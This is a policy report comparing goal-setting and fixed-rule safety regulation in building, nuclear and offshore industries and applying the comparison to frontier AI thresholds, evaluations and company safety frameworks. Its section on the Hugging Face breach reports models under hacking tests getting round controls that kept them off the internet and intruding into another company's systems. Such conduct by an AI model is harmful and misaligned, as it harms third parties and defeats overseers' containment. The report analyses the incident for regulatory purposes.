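In 1985 England replaced most of its detailed building regulations with short statements of the required result. External walls must "adequately resist the spread of fire over the walls", taking account of the building's height, use and position. Official guidance, Approved Document B, describes ways to meet this duty. For tall buildings it used to recommend insulation of limited combustibility and an outer surface with a Class 0 fire rating.

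Grenfell Tower was a 24-storey block of council flats in west London. During a refurbishment that ended in 2016, contractors covered it with panels of two thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire on the fourth floor spread to the cladding and reached the top of the building within about half an hour. It killed 72 people.

The public inquiry concluded in 2019 that the walls had not adequately resisted the spread of fire and had promoted it. The goal-setting duty therefore covered the danger, and the refurbishment had breached it. Nobody involved in designing or approving the work had realised this. They relied on certificates and the guidance. A certificate for the panels linked them to Class 0, a rating based on tests that did not show how the plastic core would behave in a real fire. The government later argued that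 a separate passage in the guidance, about "filler material", had covered the core, but much of the industry had not read it that way. The inquiry's final report in 2024 also found that manufacturers had misled customers about how their products behaved in fires.

The government later found panels similar to Grenfell's on more than 400 other tall buildings. Hundreds of architects, builders and inspectors had apparently misjudged what "adequately" required, and the specific rating in the guidance had helped mislead them. The case therefore counts against badly chosen technical tests as well as vague duties.

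Dame Judith Hackitt, a former chair of the Health and Safety Executive, reviewed the system for the government in 2018. She recommended a regime based on outcomes and did not call for a ban on combustible cladding. On the day she reported, ministers announced that they would consult on a ban, and it came into force that December. It covers blocks of flats, hospitals and some other residential buildings with a floor at least 18 metres above the ground. Nearly all the materials in a new external wall on these buildings must now be in one of the two best European classes for reaction to fire. An inspector can check a material's class without deciding whether the wall as a whole is adequate.

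England's ban on combustible cladding has needed several corrections. In 2019 the High Court struck out the part that covered blinds and shutters because ministers had not consulted on it properly. The ban did not cover hotels until 2022, when the government also prohibited panels like those on Grenfell Tower on buildings of any height.

The original duty is still in the regulations, so the ban is a fixed rule inside a goal-setting code. A wall that complies with the ban can still breach the duty, for instance if its cavities let fire travel upwards. A block of flats 15 metres high is still controlled mainly by the duty and the guidance. Parliament also strengthened the goal-setting side through the Building Safety Act 2022. Under the Act, those responsible for an occupied high-rise block of flats must prepare a safety case, and a developer cannot start building a high-rise block until a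 new regulator has approved the plans.

### American nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island happened in one of the most heavily regulated industries in the United States. The rules on emergency cooling concentrated on the sudden rupture of a reactor's largest pipe, but the accident began with a small leak through a valve that had stuck open. The operators misread their instruments and turned the cooling water down. A government study had estimated in 1975 that small leaks contributed more than large ones to the risk of a meltdown. A presidential commission warned in 1979 that regulations could become so voluminous that they harmed safety, because companies would concentrate on complying with them.

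The Nuclear Regulatory Commission nevertheless responded at first with more detailed requirements. One 1981 rule, prompted by an earlier fire at another plant, required companies to protect the spare set of cables for shutting down the reactor. Companies could separate the two sets with a barrier able to withstand fire for three hours, or place them more than 20 feet apart, with nothing flammable in between and with fire detectors and sprinklers. Many older plants did not have the space, so the Commission granted hundreds of exemptions.

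During the 1990s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to use estimates of risk to decide which requirements mattered most, an approach it calls "risk-informed" regulation. Under its maintenance rule, in force since 1996, companies set their own goals for the reliability of important equipment and monitor whether they meet them. Since 2004 companies have also been able to replace the rules on cable separation with an analysis showing that their plant meets specified fire safety goals. The Commission still uses fixed rules as well. It also keeps at least two inspectors permanently at each of the country's roughly 100 nuclear plants, according to the National Academies, so it does not depend only on what companies report.

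The new approach had its own near miss. In 2001 the Commission wanted companies to check for cracks in the lids of certain reactors by the end of the year. The owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio asked for more time, and the Commission let the plant run until February 2002, partly because of risk estimates. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold in the reactor's cooling water. In 2003 the Commission ordered companies to inspect these lids at set intervals and by set methods.

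American reactors have had far fewer serious incidents since the 1990s than in the early 1980s. But much of the improvement came before the flexible rules took effect, and the industry's own inspectors at INPO inspected plants throughout.

### Why the comparisons are hard

Countries rarely change only the wording of a duty. After Piper Alpha, Britain changed the duty, the regulator and the method of inspection at almost the same time. The American and North Sea offshore regimes differ in even more ways. Around 2016 the American regulator had about 250 inspectors and engineers for some 2,100 platforms, or more than eight per person. The British regulator had about 125 staff for about 320 installations, or fewer than three per person, and Norway had more staff than installations. North Sea companies are also larger on average, and unions there are stronger.

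Enforcement figures are just as hard to interpret. American inspectors carried out more than 20,000 inspections in 2016, most lasting a few hours, and issued nearly 2,400 notices. In 2015 British inspectors carried out 135 planned inspections, typically lasting two or three days, and 92 investigations. They found more than 750 breaches but issued only 35 notices, because they resolved most problems by working with the company. A low number of notices can mean that platforms are safe or that inspectors are lenient.

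British and American figures for offshore deaths are hard to compare. Britain averaged about 0.7 deaths a year from 2007 to 2015, and the United States nearly 4 a year from 2009 to 2016. But the American figure includes helicopter crashes and the British one does not, and the eleven deaths at Macondo make up about a third of the American total. The National Academies committee did not try to decide which regime was safer, because that was outside its task and it considered disasters too infrequent to base a comparison on.

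Even 25 years without a disaster can be only weak evidence that a law has worked. Suppose, with invented figures, that an industry has a 1 in 25 chance of a disaster each year, and that a new law halves it to 1 in 50. The chance of going 25 years without a disaster is about 36 per cent without the law (0.96 to the power of 25) and about 60 per cent with it.

Regulators try to get round this by counting smaller events. Norway combines gas leaks, fires and other incidents into a single indicator, which suggests that the risk of a major offshore accident fell by about half in a decade. Nobody has been able to confirm that figure or show how much of the fall was due to the regulations. A good record on smaller events can also be misleading. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, managers were on board to celebrate seven years without an accident that kept a worker off the job.

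### What followed each disaster

The reforms mostly moved away from whichever approach was in force. Piper Alpha, Macondo and Three Mile Island happened under detailed rules, and all three led to broader duties to manage risk. The leaky homes and Grenfell happened under goal-setting codes, and both led to more specific requirements. Goal-setting has failed elsewhere too, as in British financial regulation before the 2008 crisis and in the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, one of which exploded over Afghanistan in 2006. Either approach can look better depending on which disasters are considered. People investigating a disaster naturally look for faults in the existing law, so the reforms would probably have been much the same if neither approach were safer.

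The cases help show where each kind of duty fits. Most of the fixed rules that regulators added after things went wrong covered a single hazard, such as plastic-filled panels, walls without a drained cavity or corroding reactor lids. These hazards mostly had a known cause and a remedy that an inspector could check. The broader duties followed accidents in which several ordinary failures combined. At Piper Alpha these included a missing valve, a poor handover between shifts and walls that could not withstand a blast. Rules that covered every such combination would be very difficult to write. Every country in these cases ended up with both kinds of duty.

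The regimes that used goals also differed greatly in who checked the company's work. Specialists at the offshore regulator have to accept a company's safety case. The owners of Grenfell Tower needed approval only from the local council's building inspectors, who had many other projects to check and missed the danger. "Adequate" is the central word in both the English building regulations and the British nuclear licence, so the difference in results probably comes more from who judges adequacy than from the wording. This is based on only a handful of cases, and nuclear sites are also far fewer and richer than building projects.

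Governments have sometimes been slow to turn a goal into a fixed rule even when they knew about the danger. In 1999 a fire spread up the outside of a block of flats in Irvine, Scotland, and killed one man. A committee of MPs then recommended that cladding on tall buildings either be entirely non-combustible or pass a full-scale fire test. The government continued to rely on the general duty and its guidance, and England did not ban combustible cladding until 2018.

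## Which kind of requirement goes out of date faster

Events in 2026 mostly support the claim that fixed rules cannot keep pace with AI where a rule depends on a test score. But some other fixed rules have lasted well, and the guidance that inspectors use to apply goal-setting duties also goes out of date. Supporters of goal-setting make the claim because a rule about AI models might be out of date after a delay of only 19 weeks. England banned combustible cladding 19 years after the Irvine fire, and the ban was still useful because cladding burned in 2018 much as it had in 1999.

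### A limit based on a simulated attack

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated company network to test whether AI models can carry out a cyberattack by themselves. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Suppose a law passed in early 2026 had barred developers from releasing any model that could complete all 32 steps, unless they added specified safeguards. No model could do it at the time. The April results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and the May results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

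| Reported in 2026 | Model | Attempts that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 10 |

Opus 4.6, the best of the earlier models, averaged 16 steps, and the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22. The limit would have been out of reach at first, and two companies would have exceeded it within a few months.

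The limit would still have imposed safeguards on the first model that could take over a small, poorly defended network, just as a 30 miles per hour limit doesn't go out of date when cars get faster. But once every new frontier model can complete the simulation, the rule would treat them all alike, including any that could also break into a well-defended bank. AISI expects that simulations without defenders will soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models, and it is building harder ones.

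Lawmakers would also have had to set the number of attempts, the budget for each attempt and how often to test each model, without knowing how much these details would matter. If a model completes the attack 30 per cent of the time, a single attempt misses the danger 70 per cent of the time, and ten attempts miss it about 3 per cent of the time. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and results were still improving at that limit. One test per model would not have been enough either, because the later version of Mythos Preview finished twice as many attempts as the earlier one and solved a second simulation that no model had solved before.

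The limit might also have been too strict. The simulated network has no staff watching for intruders and does not penalise a model for setting off an alarm, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target.

### A limit that nobody could measure

METR, an American research non-profit, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's "50% time horizon" is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Suppose the law had required a government permit for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. Since 8 May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A regulator could show that a model was somewhere near or above 16 hours, but not that it had passed 24, and a company that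 wanted to avoid the permit could point this out.

METR had enlarged its test only a little over three months earlier, from 170 tasks to 228, and had raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

A lower limit would have had other problems. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A model that METR had put at 18 hours could have dropped to 14.4 and fallen below a 16-hour limit, although the model had not changed. Each evaluation also takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not evaluate every model. In May it had no figure for GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 or Claude Opus 4.7. METR never offered its measure as a legal limit.

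AISI has a similar measure for hacking tasks. It caps each task at 2.5 million tokens, which lets it compare new models with old ones but understates what the new ones can do. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. A regulator who relied on such a measure would therefore have to choose between realistic scores and scores that can be compared from year to year.

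Setting the limit higher would not help for long. On AISI's reading of METR's results, the length of software task that models can reliably complete has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. If that continues, models would reach a limit set at four times the current best task length in 8.4 months, and doubling the limit would add only another 4.2. Over the five years that British safety regulations took on average before 1972, the task length would double about 14 times, a 20,000-fold increase. The trend may well not last that long, but a legislator drafting a limit would have no sensible way to choose the number.

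### Counting computing operations

A threshold based on the computation used in training should go out of date more slowly, because it doesn't need new test questions. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations dates from 2023, when the most capable model was GPT-4, which by one estimate was trained with about twice that much computation.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that 33 publicly disclosed models had passed the EU's computation threshold by about the middle of 2025. It found another 22 that were probably below the threshold but might not be. Many developers don't publish how much computation they used, so Epoch AI infers it from models' performance on standard tests. When it checked this method on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell whether a model near the threshold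 is above it.

The number of models above the thresholds will keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. California's threshold is ten times higher, so the same problem arises there a little later. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model known to pass 10^26, and projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its scenarios for 2030 range from 61 to 528, depending mostly on investment. California's revenue test limits the effect, because a small company can pass the computing threshold and still be exempt from most of the law.

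A threshold that catches too many models wastes money, but one that misses dangerous models is more worrying, and both errors grow over time. Developers learn to get more ability out of the same computation, so a future model below the threshold may be able to do what once took far more than 10^25 operations. The training total also leaves out the extra computation that newer "reasoning" models use to work out an answer.

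Article 51 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lets it do so by delegated act, without a new law. France and Germany were already pushing for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026. In April, however, it had still not committed to a change (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). A quick legal procedure therefore does not guarantee a quick revision. Raising the threshold frees particular companies from their duties, so officials can expect an argument each time, and frequent changes give companies less of the certainty that a fixed number is meant to provide.

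### Guidance from 2014

The wording "make and implement adequate arrangements" doesn't need updating when technology changes. But inspectors need more detailed guidance to judge whether a safety case is adequate, and ONR's main set of principles for doing so dates from 2014. ONR (2025) announced a full review in September 2025 and planned to publish the new edition in summer 2026, but the planned date slipped to December. The draft schedules the next review for January 2032. The guide to reducing risks to ALARP, reissued in October 2025, is next due for review in January 2029.

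Some of ONR's planned changes show how goal-setting guidance goes out of date. In a consultation paper, ONR (2026) says it will replace the term "computer-based safety systems" with "programmable safety systems", because the old term no longer covers all the equipment in use. The draft also drops the principles written for the graphite in Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors and relies on general principles for all materials, because ONR wants the guidance to be technology-neutral. ONR is also raising the yearly dose to a person off the site below which inspectors will normally take no further interest, from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts. The numbers in a goal-setting regime can therefore go out of date like any others, and a revision can loosen them.

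An outdated principle does less harm than an outdated rule because nobody has to follow it. Under ONR's draft, inspectors should not apply each principle rigidly and should consider a licensee's alternative on its merits. ONR can also update parts of its guidance early, as it did in June 2026 when it revised its advice on safety cases without waiting for the new book (ONR, *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026). But when guidance is out of date, inspectors have to rely more on their own judgement, which makes their decisions harder for companies to predict.

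This pace is workable for nuclear power because reactors last for decades. The graphite reactors at Torness power station in Scotland have been generating since 1988. When a company builds several reactors to one design, ONR may let it use the last plant as a template for the next without reopening the old safety arguments, if the risks are low and the company takes account of what it has learned.

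AI developers can rarely reuse their arguments in this way. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Opus 4.7 was out by May. A safety case that relied on Opus 4.5 failing a hacking test would prove little about Opus 4.7. If an AI regulator copied ONR's timetable, its inspectors in 2031 would be judging models by principles written in 2026. Those principles would be about as dated as a five-year-old rule set by a legislature, except that inspectors could legally ignore them.

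### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models with some of their safeguards reduced. The models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI had never released was mainly responsible, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). KQED reported that the company had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test or attack anyone else. OpenAI learned what had happened only after Hugging Face had found and announced the intrusion.

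Most drafted AI rules, of either kind, apply when a company releases a model to the public. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023, so a rule about release can leave a powerful model unregulated for months. The kill switch bill in Congress would apparently have missed the breach for this reason. The EU's AI Act might have missed it too, even though its duty to "mitigate" systemic risks is open-ended. The Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, as cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* points out. However, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and lawyers disagree about what happens when a contained test becomes a real one, according to MLex (2026). Another complication is that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe.

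California's SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover internal use. But the duty to report incidents depends on the law's definition of "critical safety incident", and the breach did not trigger that duty, according to a Politico report cited in TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Arnold and Llerena (2026) were less certain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubting that the breach would clearly fall under the California, New York or Illinois definitions. State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, would have covered it, though as the bill's author he has an interest in saying so.

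Data protection law coped best, although it was not written for AI. Under British and European law, an organisation has to report a breach of personal data whether or not a person caused it. The drafters deliberately made this duty independent of technology, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). The duty is partly prescriptive, because it sets a 72-hour deadline, but it applied without amendment to an attack that nobody had imagined when the law was written. It has lasted because lawmakers defined a breach by what happens to the data.

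So the scope of the law mattered more than its form. A fixed rule that no model under test may have a route to the internet would have applied, and investigators could have proved the violation from computer records without debating what was adequate. The rule probably wouldn't have prevented the breach, because OpenAI already had controls meant to block internet access and the models defeated them. A licence condition requiring adequate arrangements during training and testing would also have applied. Under that condition, an inspector might have asked beforehand whether a model good at hacking could break out of its own test, and how OpenAI would notice if it did. That is the best argument for the goal-setting condition here, but it assumes a good inspector, and hindsight makes those questions look more obvious than they were.

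### Hazards, tests and safeguards

People who argue about whether AI rules go out of date are often talking about different parts of a rule. A rule can contain a list of hazards, a test for them and a safeguard, and these go out of date at different speeds.

A list of hazards goes out of date when a new danger appears that is not on it, and nothing alerts the regulator when this happens. The EU's Code of Practice, for example, sets reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that neither deadline obviously applies if a model does something nobody intended and causes no measurable harm. Goal-setting conditions handle hazards better. The model licence condition earlier in this report requires the developer to look for dangers that nobody has identified, and ONR's draft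 replaces its separate expectations for particular hazards, inside and outside a plant, with principles that cover all of them. A short fixed list can still be useful as a minimum, as long as the developer also has to look beyond it.

Tests go out of date fastest, and neither kind of requirement solves this. An inspector judging whether a developer's arrangements are adequate will look at many of the same test results that a fixed rule would use, so an outdated test misleads the inspector too. Goal-setting conditions at least let everyone drop a bad test without changing the law. A developer can rewrite its own arrangements in a week, but it may also replace a hard test with an easy one. The standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed would avoid this by choosing the tests for all companies. METR's enlarged set of tasks reached its limit after only about three months, so his suggestion of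 quarterly revision may be justified, even though it looked expensive next to the savings from a fixed rule.

Rules on safeguards vary the most in how quickly they go out of date. After watching a model take over a simulated network, AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control who has access, configure systems securely and keep detailed logs. Security staff gave much the same advice twenty years ago, and a fixed rule requiring these measures at AI companies would probably still make sense in ten years. Safeguards built around a particular model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, may not work on the next one. A goal-setting duty works better for these because it requires the developer to replace a filter that stops working. Isolating a model during tests falls between the two. A rule that the model must not reach the internet will stay sensible, but a barrier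 strong enough for one model may not contain the next, so lawmakers should fix the result and leave the choice of barrier to the developer and its inspector.

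## Whether self-written frameworks set a real standard

Critics of goal-setting expect companies that write their own arrangements to make them vague or undemanding, because the companies must pay to meet them. Developers began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, before any law required them, and twelve companies had done so by late 2025. Outsiders have since graded these frameworks, which provides some evidence on whether the critics are right.

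### How outsiders graded the frameworks

The most detailed grading comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve documents against 65 criteria that SaferAI adapted from nuclear power, aviation and other high-risk industries. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept from each danger. A company scores 0 per cent on a criterion its framework never mentions, 25 per cent for a sparse treatment and 100 per cent for an exemplary one. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". The criteria form four groups of equal weight, so Anthropic's total of 34 per cent is the average of its group scores of 26, 21, 41 and 49.

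The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and six subjects, including safety frameworks. The institute, which campaigns for binding rules on AI, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and gave it to seven experts, most of them professors. They awarded grades from A+ to F and decided for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence.

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | SaferAI total (2025) | Future of Life Institute, frameworks only (2026) |
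|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% | C |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% | D |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% | |

The other seven companies in SaferAI's study scored between 8 per cent (Cohere) and 24 per cent (G42, from the United Arab Emirates). G42 came third overall, and the paper discloses that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. Four companies in the Future of Life Institute's index (Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai) had published no framework and received a D- or an F.

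Neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute published a figure for how often its graders agreed. At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria and another scored governance. Two colleagues then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. The Future of Life Institute averages its experts' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. By contrast, under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, AI companies would report how closely the people marking a model's answers agreed.

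The two gradings rank the five companies in the table almost identically, with only Meta and Google DeepMind changing places. Their rank correlation is 0.9, where 1 means identical. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds because there are only five companies, and the Future of Life Institute took its indicators and some of its evidence on frameworks from SaferAI. The two also judged different versions of Anthropic's policy. They disagree more about how bad the frameworks are, since a B- would pass most exams but 34 per cent would not. SaferAI describes its own benchmark as aspirational.

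Both gradings mainly measure what companies promise on paper, and a company may do more or less than it promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had led people to expect. A company can also score well for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high to catch a dangerous model.

The lowest scores still show what companies left out altogether. Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet identified, and none scored above 10 per cent. None gave a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a limit on the share of attempts to trick the model that succeed. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

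### Promises an inspector could check

An inspector can check a promise if two people with the same evidence would agree on whether the company had kept it. The leading frameworks contain some promises that meet this test and many that don't. The Anthropic examples below come from Anthropic (2026), the February announcement of version 3.0 of its policy, and from version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The OpenAI examples come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying in August 2026, and the Google DeepMind examples from version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues.

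| Company | An inspector could check | Nobody could check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It will publish reports on the risks of its models "every 3-6 months" | It will explore "ambitious and possibly unconventional ways to achieve unprecedented levels of security" |
| OpenAI | It puts test results "into a Capabilities Report that is submitted to the SAG", its internal Safety Advisory Group | Its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
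| Google DeepMind | It matches dangerous capabilities to levels on a published security scale, and at one level "substantially strengthened security is therefore recommended" | Its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" |

Anyone can check Anthropic's first promise against a calendar. Checking OpenAI's requires access to the company, but an inspector with that access could ask for the report and compare its date with the release date. Google DeepMind's example is weaker. An inspector could establish which level the company had reached on the security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. But the company only "recommended" stronger security, so falling short would not clearly break a promise.

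The promises in the right-hand column fail for different reasons. Almost any research project, including a failed one, would count as exploring ambitious ways to achieve security. "Sufficiently minimize" is vague in the same way as "adequate" in a nuclear licence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for OpenAI's safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's leaders currently decide whether the safeguards suffice, and they may accept whatever risk remains. A regulator could make that decision instead, and could defend it if it had something to compare the safeguards with.

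Even an excellent inspector could not enforce Google DeepMind's wording, because whenever the company leaves a safety case unchanged, it can say it did not deem an update necessary. The previous version of the framework stated that the safety case "will be updated". A licence could make OpenAI's phrase workable by changing who applies it, but Google DeepMind would have to rewrite its sentence.

Promises that are easy to check are often less important. Anthropic could publish a report on time every quarter without including anything useful. An unclear threshold can still affect a company that takes it seriously. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "critical" level for hacking. OpenAI had written the threshold, run the tests and judged the results itself,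 and it still reached a commercially awkward conclusion.

California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation. Missing a publication date presumably would, but a court would probably not penalise a company for breaking a promise to be unconventional. Anthropic and OpenAI have also written separate documents to comply with the new laws. OpenAI (2026) published its version in May and described its Preparedness Framework as including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Some of the companies' more ambitious promises are therefore probably in documents that the state cannot enforce.

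### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, consisted largely of promises to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a stated capability threshold. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, write that the old policy defined the safeguards each level required and committed the company to pause if it did not have them. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. According to Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

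Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy is that one company cannot make the world safe by pausing on its own. Suppose four companies have similar models, and one pauses for six months to improve its safeguards. The public still faces the risk from the other three, while the company that paused loses customers and perhaps its influence over how the technology develops. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to bring its own risk down to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It now argues that this could leave the least careful developers setting the pace. Anthropic accepts that this situation "has not yet arisen".

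Its second reason is that the thresholds proved hard to apply. Anthropic had expected to know when a model passed one. In biology, its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But the tests are too easy for a pass to prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

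Anthropic also doubted that it could build the strongest safeguards by itself. RAND says its highest security level, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to follow some of the industry-wide recommendations only if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals and grades its own progress, but the goals are "not hard commitments". In return, it has added the regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, review by outside experts. Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July.

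The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw its retreat as a broken promise, and that some now consider safety commitments from any AI company worthless. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute wants Anthropic to reverse it.

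The old pledge was weaker than some critics remember. The 2025 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival had developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, and Stelling and colleagues scored its commitment to halt at only 50 per cent. But the critics have a good point about timing, because a promise to pause matters mainly when it is expensive to keep, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before then. Anthropic did at least publish its reasons at length, which not every company has done.

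Other companies have moved the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI said it would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). It had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework also lets the company consider how much risk its model adds to that of models competitors have already released. When several companies have clauses like these, the least cautious one can loosen the standard for all of them by releasing first. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having weakened or voided pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as the voluntary system eroding before governments had built a replacement.

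Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause is strong evidence against relying on frameworks that a company can change alone, but weaker evidence against licence conditions. If the pledge had been part of a licensee's approved arrangements, Anthropic would have needed the regulator's agreement to drop it, and its rivals would have faced similar conditions. Anthropic's own preferred solution is close to this. It wants third parties to oversee all the relevant developers, decide which of them must argue that their systems are safe, and determine which of those arguments "are adequate".

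### What gives "adequate" its meaning

Nuclear inspectors can apply a vague word because they can compare a company's arrangements with relevant good practice, numerical targets, and decades of safety cases that ONR and its predecessors have assessed. An inspector who doubts a cooling system can look up which systems other stations use and why earlier inspectors accepted them.

For AI, good practice is most settled in computer security, where companies can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision from any of the twelve companies on each criterion. It would get 74 per cent for protecting its models from theft, but only 40 per cent for safeguards against misuse by customers. The EU's Code of Practice and *STREAM (ChemBio)* also set out some good practice. But STREAM covers how to report a test, which may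 leave open what result is good enough.

Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It therefore recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety, which is essentially a safety case. It also admits that one company's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". A regulator starting now would face the same difficulty with every company it licensed.

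The companies' frameworks contain almost no numerical targets. ONR's draft principles state how rare accidents that kill 100 people or more should be, but none of the twelve companies combines severity and probability in this way. xAI uses the figure of 100 deaths to define the harm it wants to prevent, and OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Neither gives a probability, so their definitions don't show whether a 1 in 50 chance of that harm would be acceptable.

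Companies have a fairly good excuse for not putting a number on the risk they would accept. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of an accident partly from records of how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable records of how often terrorists succeed in making a weapon with a chatbot's help, so a precise estimate of that risk would be mostly guesswork. Companies could still state the chance they would tolerate and explain how uncertain their estimates are.

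There is hardly any record of past decisions either. Anthropic produced what it calls a prototype of its risk reports only in May 2025. Building such a record also requires someone who can accept or reject what companies submit. California, New York and Illinois give nobody that power over a framework, so their laws could operate for decades without producing an official ruling on what counts as adequate.

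### Whether the vagueness is temporary

Defenders of goal-setting reply that vagueness is normal at an early stage. Good practice in the nuclear industry also had to develop, and could do so only once companies had written their methods down. When every developer has to publish a framework, outsiders can compare them and ask a company with a weak one why it does not do what its rival does.

There is some evidence that self-written frameworks set a real standard. Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and that some companies installed similar filters against biological weapons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the documents without scoring them, identifies nine shared elements, including plans for accountability and for updating the policy. It also notes substantial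 differences, such as xAI and Magic relying heavily on numerical benchmarks.

The defenders' strongest evidence is SaferAI's finding that a framework combining the best provisions would score 54 per cent overall, three times the median. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from outside the five leading developers. G42 promises yearly external audits, for example, and Naver, a South Korean company, promises to test its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold. A regulator could use a list of the best provisions much as ONR uses relevant good practice, by expecting every company to match it or justify an alternative. Some of the promises may be generous because companies with less capable models are less likely to have to act on them.

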